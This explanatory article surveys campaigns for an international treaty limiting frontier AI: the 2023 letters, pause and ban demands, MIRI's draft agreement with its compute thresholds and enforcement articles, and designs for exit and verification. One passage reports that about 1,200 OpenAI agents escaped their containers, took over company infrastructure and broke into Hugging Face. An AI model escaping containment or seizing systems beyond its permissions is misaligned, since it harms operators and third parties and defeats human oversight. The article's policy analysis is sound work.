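# Campaigns for an International AI Treaty and How AI Companies' Support for It Is Judged

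## What is an AI treaty, and who is asking for one?

An AI treaty is a legally binding agreement between states that limits how they and their companies develop advanced AI. No such treaty exists. Since 2023, a growing number of campaign groups and scientists, and more recently employees of AI companies, have asked governments to negotiate one or at least prepare for one. They are concerned with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems at any given time. Their main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Several companies say they want to build superintelligence. The campaigners argue that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and that competitors who fear one another will not stop voluntarily.

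### How a treaty binds states

A state's representatives first sign the agreed text of a treaty, but signing alone rarely obliges the state to carry it out. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out most of these rules, a state that has signed but not yet ratified must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state agrees to be bound by ratifying the treaty, after getting whatever approval its constitution requires. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve. The treaty enters into force when the conditions in its text are met, usually a certain number of ratifications, sometimes by named states.

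That last condition can keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and more than 170 states have ratified it, but it has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 listed states and several of them have not ratified it. Those include the United States and China, and an AI treaty without these two countries would limit very little. Withdrawal terms also matter. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal under that clause in 2003.

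"Binding" means that a breach is a legal wrong. No police force compels obedience, but a breach entitles the other parties to suspend their own obligations or take countermeasures. A political agreement gives them no such right. In September 2026 Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). A government that ignored the declaration would embarrass itself but break no law. A company's voluntary pledge is weaker still, because it commits no state to anything. The same month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures that has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

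The weaker forms do take less time. Ministers can adopt a declaration in an afternoon, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was quick for a treaty, entered into force twenty months after it opened for signature.

### The collective action problem

A developer (a company that builds frontier AI) could slow down if it thought its work was dangerous, and a government could order its own developers to do so. The obstacle is that rivals may keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks commercial and strategic defeat.

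In the table below, A and B might be two companies or two countries. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and their ranking matters more than their size.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players prefer slowing together (3 each) to racing together (1 each), but they end up racing. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Trust does not change this. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* to A on average, while racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Racing is worth exactly 1 more for any *p*, even when A is certain that B will slow.

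A treaty can change the payoffs. Suppose inspectors catch a racing party with probability *d*, and the others then impose a penalty *c*, such as sanctions or cutting off its supply of chips. Racing now loses *d* × *c* on average, so slowing becomes the better choice once that product exceeds 1. Better verification, the means by which each party checks on the others, allows a milder penalty. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 2, but with a 90% chance it only needs to exceed about 1.1.

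Many campaigners would dispute the table's payoff of 4 for winning the race. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower every government. If the winner loses control of what it has built, winning might be worth only 2. Each side's best response to the other slowing is then to slow too, and A should slow whenever 3*p* is greater than *p* + 1, meaning whenever A thinks B is more likely than not to slow. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and its players need reassurance far more than punishment. Much of the disagreement over AI treaties is about this payoff. Someone who expects superintelligence to give its builder a lasting advantage sees a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who expects it to escape its builder's control sees an assurance game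 in which both sides are afraid and would be glad to stop.

### The letters of 2023

The present campaigns grew out of two short texts from the spring of 2023. One was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. They did not ask for a treaty. The letter drew 31,810 signatures, but no leading developer paused. Elon Musk, who had signed, later founded his own AI developer, xAI, as TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* recounts.

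The other text, released on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, was a single sentence. Its signatories agreed that the world should treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement drew this broad group of signatories without committing them to any particular policy, and some commentators suspected the executives of seeking good publicity or friendly regulation. Campaigners have nonetheless relied on it ever since, because the companies' own leaders had publicly acknowledged the danger by signing it.

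### From an option to pause to a permanent ban

Demands on governments now range from preparation to outright prohibition, and it is easy to confuse support for one with support for another.

The weakest request is for the means to slow AI development later. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. By 6 October, the statement had 1,386 signatories, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026). US agreement to the request would not require any developer to slow down. The blogger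 Zvi also notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want mechanisms for future coordination and have not called for a change of pace now.

Red lines are specific AI uses or behaviours that states agree never to allow, such as helping to design biological weapons. About 200 politicians and scientists called for them in September 2025. A developer could respect such a red line and still race to build more powerful AI.

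Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The signatories of a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could check. They added that this should not replace government action. Team Human, a campaign fronted by YouTube creators, wants governments to slow AI. Signatories of its *Keep Humans in Control of AI* call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Its founders say they paid no creator to join, though the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors AI safety videos by some of the creators, as Diario TI reports.

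A pause is a temporary halt to making frontier AI more capable. PauseAI, an international federation of local volunteer and protest groups, wants one now. Its October 2024 proposal (PauseAI, 2024) called for a treaty signed by every UN member state and for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that would approve large training runs. The pause would cover any general model more powerful than GPT-4 unless its developer could guarantee safety. One of the tests is whether training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of computing work. Developers passed that mark long ago, so a limit that would have stopped further advances in 2023 would now forbid new training runs for anything near the current frontier. This makes the demand much stronger than it was when campaigners first set the limit. Hundreds of people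 marched through London with the British branch in November 2026, and some called for an immediate moratorium, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

The demand with the most signatures is a conditional ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories soon after the release, and the Future of Life Institute's latest tally is 134,015. Anyone can sign, subject to email checks and filters for duplicates, so the total is evidence of public reach but only weak evidence of expert opinion. The prominent signatories are better evidence of how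 broad the support is. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists Hinton and Bengio alongside the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

The thirty-word statement doesn't specify who decides that a consensus is broad, how anyone would measure buy-in, or when ordinary frontier work becomes the development of superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed it, wrote that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That description is fair if adequate measures are possible. However, Miotti sees no technical solution in sight, and PauseAI acknowledges that the problem may have no solution, in which case it says training of such systems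 should never resume. People who share these doubts can foresee no end to the conditional ban.

Four of the main groups ask for a ban of this general kind, though they come at it differently.

The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the Statement and the 2023 pause letter, was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It is by far the richest, with an endowment of $665.8 million in 2021, most of it from a cryptocurrency gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, wants governments to act without waiting for a treaty. In September 2026 he urged every country to license advanced AI, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar companies that don't comply from its market. He also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors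 with little human input.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs, focuses on legislators. It seeks an international prohibition on superintelligence under a "trust but verify" regime, a phrase from nuclear arms control. It adapts one text for several countries, and its *Campaign Statement* for Germany mistakenly names Canada as the state that should negotiate the regime. The same statement says that company heads have warned of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". That is stronger than the sentence those executives signed in 2023, which called both risks priorities but did not compare their size.

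The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, spent most of its two decades on the technical problem of controlling AI before it turned to policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it, and Nate Soares heads it. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was among its largest donors in the late 2010s. MIRI has gone further than the other groups in drafting treaty language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a halt to superintelligence development until it can proceed safely.

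Stop the AI Race, a protest movement founded by Michael Trazzi, had shifted its demands from companies to governments by November 2026. At an earlier march, protesters wanted the head of every major developer to publicly commit to pausing if every other major developer credibly did the same. The novelist Robin Sloan, who took part, admired this as a goal the companies could conceivably meet. It is also the offer a player in an assurance game should make. According to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, about 150 people in San Francisco, with simultaneous rallies in some twenty cities, later called on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence.

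Stop AI is a separate and more radical group that protests outside developers' offices in San Francisco. It wants governments to permanently ban the development of artificial general intelligence and to shut down OpenAI. General intelligence usually means AI at roughly human level, so the ban would apply to less capable AI than the limits the other groups propose.

This ranking is based on what each demand would ultimately prohibit. In the short run the order can reverse, because a pause would halt work at every frontier developer at once, whereas a ban on superintelligence, read narrowly, would let them all continue until one came close to building it. Some politicians ask for both, as the Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari did in November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

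### The case against a treaty

Opponents object for several reasons. Some think the danger is overstated. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,370 business founders, academics and others signed a letter in July 2023 insisting that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity", and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, attributes the AI security incidents of 2026 mainly to engineering failures. If they are right, a treaty would give up benefits to prevent a disaster that was not going to happen. Others accept that there is some risk but object to the losses a slowdown would bring. It would delay new medicines and scientific results along with the hazards, and Axios puts the share of the stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40%. Some fear that rivals would cheat or never join. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say that the Future of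 Life Institute's efforts would slow innovation and cede ground to China, and inspectors can find a data centre far more easily than a better algorithm running inside it. Others worry that an agency able to refuse any large training run would hold great power over a general-purpose technology, and that a freeze would favour whoever was ahead when it began. PauseAI's long-term programme gives this worry some support. Once training becomes feasible on consumer hardware, the group would have governments consider restricting the publication of more efficient algorithms and limiting improvements in computer chips.

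## What would the proposed treaties require?

Several of these objections depend on the exact terms of a treaty. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, of MIRI's technical governance team, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They call the numbers in it guesses and acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not exist. They also acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. They would accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction far too high. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, restates the terms more briefly.

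### The ban and its thresholds

Under Article I, no party may develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to, and each party must stop anyone in its territory from doing so. That ban alone would be hard to apply because nobody knows how much more progress would produce a superintelligence, so a developer could always insist that its next model would fall short. Article I therefore also covers activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence. Under Article II, if a developer exceeds the agreement's limits without permission, the parties legally presume that it is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector would only have to measure the computing, not prove intent.

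The presumption matters because the formal definition is no use as a test. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely check a model for that. In practice the thresholds do the work:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling anybody.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs permission and inspectors watch the run.
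- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- For post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, the ceiling is 10^23 FLOP. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training.

The lower ceiling on post-training deals with models already released. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and they had published many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

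The MIRI researchers would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit training compute because no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They deliberately set the limit below the frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The agreement would therefore let today's models keep running but forbid anyone to train comparable ones from scratch.

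### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to train a new general-purpose language model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, using 256 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as the draft's unit of computing capacity. On the draft's own assumptions about speed (8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's peak rate), each H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. The run then takes

3 × 10^23 ÷ (256 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 1.2 million seconds, or about 14 days.

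This run is thirty times the 10^22 threshold but below the 10^24 ceiling, so the company needs permission. Its government must report the run in advance and hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of how much computing the run will use. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, must then approve it in writing, and either can refuse. The code may use only techniques from an approved list. Once training starts, the agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it looks dangerous.

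The company would break the law if it instead spent the same 3 × 10^23 FLOP on improving a model released in 2025, because that is three times the post-training limit. A training run ten times as large, the size of DeepSeek-V3's, would also be illegal unless the technical body granted one of the draft's exemptions for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing.

The company might also try to do the original run in secret on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that escapes monitoring, which would take about 219 days. That would be a violation, but the limit on chips would not physically prevent it. The researchers chose 16 because a run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years on that many chips, which they think is impractical. A company could still secretly complete smaller runs that are well within the range requiring permission.

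### Chips and research

A limit on computing is hard to enforce without knowing where the chips are. Article V gives each party 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities open to inspectors. Parties must update their register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres do not have to relocate.

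Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories. Monitoring them is easier because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Under Article VII, companies could keep running existing AI models as long as inspectors could confirm that nobody was using the chips for illegal training. Otherwise, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

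The permission to keep running existing models may already be out of date. When the researchers wrote the draft, existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much. They warned that once models could do so, an agreement would have to control their use as well as their training, which would be more intrusive. Running models have since caused a different kind of serious trouble. According to Trager (2026), about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their digital containers in the spring of 2026, took over part of the company's infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models. A cap on new training would not by itself have prevented this.

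Article VIII, which restricts research, is the part of the draft that comes closest to the fears about excessive power. The researchers call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but include them because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year in recent years. If that continued, after four years a training run at the 10^24 ceiling would achieve what had required 81 (3^4) times as much computing at the start. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and to the level of a home computer a year or two after that. A treaty that capped computing but did not restrict research on algorithms would therefore either stop working or have to police home computers.

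The draft therefore covers research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, methods of spreading training across many small sites, and improvements in AI chips and how factories make them. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal. To check compliance, officials could interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. The researchers who wrote the draft think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

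The researchers' main precedent is American law on nuclear secrets, which treats certain information as restricted from the moment someone thinks of it. This precedent is awkward because the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates free speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but then dropped the case. The researchers answer the broader charge of authoritarianism by arguing that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling superintelligence, which would be far worse. That answer should satisfy someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it does little to reassure someone who doubts that it is coming and sees only the monitoring of scientists.

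### Who would run it

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, so each would have a veto. The director-general of the Coalition Technical Body, which would sit below the Council, could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days without the Council's approval. Other states could join the agreement and send representatives to the division that classifies research, but they would have no vote on the Council unless it admitted them as members. Amendments would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed on them.

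The researchers want few decision-makers so that the rules can change quickly, and they argue that nothing will work without the United States and China. But the two countries also need other states to take part. The researchers estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the two countries alone would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone in a third country did. The agreement mainly offers third countries access to AI chips. Parties can buy them under supervision, while sales to other states are refused by default.

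Any party can ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council must approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each use their veto to block an inspection on their own soil. To compensate, the draft lets both countries rely on their own intelligence services and gives them everything the technical body learns.

### Force against states that refuse

Article XII applies to any state that tries to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined the treaty. Parties would normally begin with trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or if there was no time for them, a party could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy the data centre by military force.

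Under the article, force must be a last resort and proportionate to the threat, and the attacker must publish its targets and the terms on which it will stop. The attacker may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate. However, a single party may act on "credible evidence" without asking the Council, which reviews the attack only afterwards. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

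The legal basis for using force is also weak. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is hard to describe as an armed attack. A treaty also cannot bind a state that has not consented to it, so an outside state would not have to accept any agreement among the parties that bombing its data centre is not aggression.

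The researchers reply that states already behave this way, and that writing down when force is acceptable is safer than leaving it unclear. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that states sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, while the two countries closest to superintelligence both do. Using Article XII against either of them would be very dangerous, so the agreement depends on both wanting it to succeed.

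### Two earlier drafts

Earlier proposals used the same kind of limit as MIRI's draft but organised power differently. Miotti wrote an early version of ControlAI's demand while working at the AI company Conjecture. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21 FLOP upwards. The company in the worked example would therefore have to satisfy national safety rules but would not need a Chinese inspector's signature.

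In other respects this short text is stricter than MIRI's. It bans human-level AI as well as superintelligence. It also requires states to ban the possession and use of any system above the threshold, including existing ones. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, took more than ten times the permitted computing, so states joining the treaty would have had to switch it off. But the text counts only 32-bit operations, and developers do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer could argue that its run contained hardly any FLOP under the treaty's definition. MIRI's draft closes this gap by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

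The 2023 treaty has few means of enforcing these bans. States would report their own hardware, promise to negotiate in good faith over an agency to verify compliance, and settle disputes through talks. The treaty would enter into force once any two states had ratified it. This would keep it from stalling before it took effect, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has, but it could exist for years without binding any frontier developer.

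*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book. It has the same limits on FLOP and chips as MIRI's later draft, and much of the same wording. The two differ mainly in governance. This draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency that answers to a conference in which every party has one vote. The agency's council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and most decisions would need only a majority. No country could veto an inspection of its own territory.

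Small states would obviously prefer this, but the United States and China might not accept inspections on a majority vote of other countries, and MIRI's researchers seem to have concluded that they would not. MIRI's later draft also narrows the limits on research. The book's version restricts all research into AI methods other than machine learning, and it lets officials monitor researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their employment. MIRI's draft restricts those other methods only where they would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or undermine verification, and it drops the word "whereabouts".

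### Narrower designs

Other proposals ask governments for less, in the hope of getting it sooner. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* seeks an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It does not specify the red lines, which probably made it easier to sign but leaves the hardest part to the negotiators. Less than four weeks before the deadline, there is no binding agreement. Red lines would also need a different kind of measurement. An inspector can count chips without knowing anything about a model, but enforcing a ban on AI that helps design biological weapons requires testing what the model can do.

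In October 2026, about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for an international body to enforce safety standards on incidents and on containment, which means keeping AI systems inside the environments meant to hold them. The body would deal with failures like the attack on Hugging Face. Governments could set it up without agreeing on whether anyone should ever build superintelligence.

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would start with the middle powers, states other than the United States and China that have diplomatic and market weight. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members should admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept pre-release testing and independent audits. They want these countries to agree on common red lines before the AI summit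 in Geneva in June 2027.

Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, has made the most developed case for starting small. Writing in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, Trager sees little hope at present that China and the United States will sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI, but argues that a standards body could be running within months. The model is the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. G7 leaders created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, which needed no ratification. Its assessors check whether each country's laws and regulators are adequate, but don't inspect banks themselves. Countries that fall short go on a grey list or a black list. Banks then avoid blacklisted countries for fear of huge fines and of losing the relationships they need to handle dollars. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and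 about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

An AI body that followed this pattern would write safety standards, certify the countries whose laws met them and ask members to trade AI technology only with certified countries. The standards might ban models that pose serious biological risks and require outside evaluation of the rest. They might also allow recursive self-improvement only under strict oversight and only if people could stop it. If a country did not meet the standards, the Netherlands could refuse to sell it chip-making machines, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Members would adopt all this by political declaration, so it would not be an AI treaty in the sense used here.

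Trager sees an advantage in checking laws, because they are public. Since a good law does not guarantee that a laboratory obeys it, Trager would also use data from cloud computing companies and information that developers share with one another. The comparison with finance is weakest on enforcement, where it matters most. Financial blacklisting hurts because banks everywhere need dollars and the United States backs the threat. In AI, the United States is one of the two countries that most need restraining. If the body refused to certify the United States, members would have to cut themselves off from the country that designs most of the world's AI chips. The proposal therefore depends heavily on Washington and Beijing joining, which Trager expects them to do, especially if their trading partners join.

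Fortune (2026) had published a similar argument in May, with sharper criticism of the nuclear analogy. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites and tests that others could verify, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. MIRI's researchers would answer that chips are the equivalent of uranium because they are scarce, expensive and made in very few places. Both descriptions are accurate. Controlling chips is a good way to stop very large training runs but a poor way to make thousands of companies use existing models safely.

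Governments could have both a standards body and a treaty. MIRI's researchers expect governments to approach their agreement in stages, starting with a joint American and Chinese promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Secure communication channels, confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs would follow, and governments would negotiate limits only after that. The researchers disagree with Trager about timing because they think that with every year of delay, more chips and better algorithms spread around the world, until no agreement could be verified.

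### How would an agreement end?

Most people who want to limit AI development also want the limits to end one day, but they have seldom said how. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave.

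Finke imagines a cap on training compute signed by China and the members of NATO, with some capable states still outside and no means for the parties to shut down one another's chips. A good condition for relaxing the cap should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the danger has really fallen. The parties should be able to verify it, it should leave them enough sovereignty that they are willing to sign, and it should have worked before. Finke ranks accuracy as the most important of these, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and grades seven possible conditions:

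| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
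| Parties specify the condition later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

No condition does well on every criterion. A date is easy to verify, but it has no connection with safety, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. If the condition is a count of incidents, anyone who wants to keep the cap could stage one. Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only condition that Finke grades as highly accurate, but it is very hard to measure. In Finke's example, a developer's testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make its system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the original test would have relaxed its limits too early.

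The same difficulty affects the Future of Life Institute's demand for "broad scientific consensus" before anyone builds superintelligence. Governments could appoint a council of experts to decide when that consensus exists, but they might weigh the risks differently from the council, and Finke expects them to hesitate to give it that much power.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. This is meant to give a party time to respond if an outsider suddenly starts to catch up.

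MIRI's agreement has no end date, and none of its articles lists conditions for lifting the limits. The accompanying paper suggests some, including a safety field with years of proven success and a globally monitored AI project, but the Executive Council would decide whether to lift them. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would remain subject to Article XII afterwards.

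The two designs therefore favor different parties when negotiations fail. MIRI's limits stay unless both the United States and China agree to lift them, so either country could keep them in place long after the danger had passed. A government that wants to resume the race could end Finke's limits just by stalling, because they lapse unless the parties agree on something. Finke partly anticipates this and suggests that agreement among some of the parties might be enough. Governments that are unsure about the danger will find a five-year cap much easier to sign, but it gives them less protection if the problem takes decades, as MIRI's researchers think it may.

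The table sets the designs side by side. Only the first three are complete treaty texts.

| Design | Scope | Parties | Trigger | Enforcement | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Superintelligence, large training runs, AI chips, some research | United States and China first, then all states | Permission from 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24; monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s | Inspectors, sanctions, force as a last resort | No end date; 12 months' notice and loss of large chip clusters |
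| Draft published with If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Nearly the same, with broader limits on research | All states, through a new agency | Same numbers | Same steps, with inspections by majority vote | No end date; 12 months' notice and loss of large chip clusters |
| Miotti's compute cap | Human-level AI and superintelligence; possession and use as well as training | Any two states to begin | Regulation from 10^21 FLOP; ban above 10^24 | National law; an agency to follow | Agency may lift the cap on compelling evidence of safety; 6 months' notice |
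| Finke's example | Training compute | NATO members and China | A cap set by the parties | Mainly reputation | Five years, with a possible two more; 4 months' notice |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Unacceptable risks, not yet listed | All governments | Crossing a red line | "Robust", but undefined | Not specified |
| Scientists' letter of October 2026 | Containment and incidents | States that join the body | A breach of safety standards | An international body | Would depend on the founding text |
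| Trager's standards body | Safety practices and national regulation | Willing states, ideally including the United States and China | National laws that fall short of the standards | Loss of certification and of trade in AI technology | No treaty to withdraw from |

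## Could such a treaty be verified, and would states keep to it?

None of these designs can work if a party can cheat without the others noticing in time to respond. Campaigners hear this objection more often than any other. The Internet Governance Project, whose researchers work on digital policy, restated it in June 2026, just after Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to pause. The researchers doubt that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union trust one another enough to stop, or would open their best hardware and software to foreign inspectors. They argue that even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, nobody could force a powerful state to comply, and that a pause that did work would mean systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

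The answer depends partly on engineering and partly on a prediction about what governments will accept. Most of the people who have studied the engineering in detail want a treaty, so the problems they concede deserve more weight than their assurances that verification would work.

### What inspectors would have to do

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that anyone with enough chips to break the agreement must be subject to its controls. (A GPU is the kind of chip that runs most AI.) The paper derives three tasks from this: keeping new chips from reaching anyone outside the control system, finding the chips already outside it, and stopping owners from misusing the chips inside it.

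Tracking new chips looks feasible. TSMC and ASML are bottlenecks, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guesses that about three factories worldwide produce the processors. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and if tracking failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory isn't feasible for now because making frontier chips takes such a large and complex plant. Thieves could still divert chips in transit, which matters more if cheating takes only a few.

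To stop misuse, inspectors could live on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the task solvable because of this last resort. But cutting the power would also end the legal use of existing models, so engineers are looking for checks that would let a data centre keep running.

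*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for such a verification system. A device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything passing through. The inspectors would keep these fingerprints, while the data stayed with the operator. The inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which would rerun the work. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.999^3200). The inspectors would never read the company's secrets, and neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

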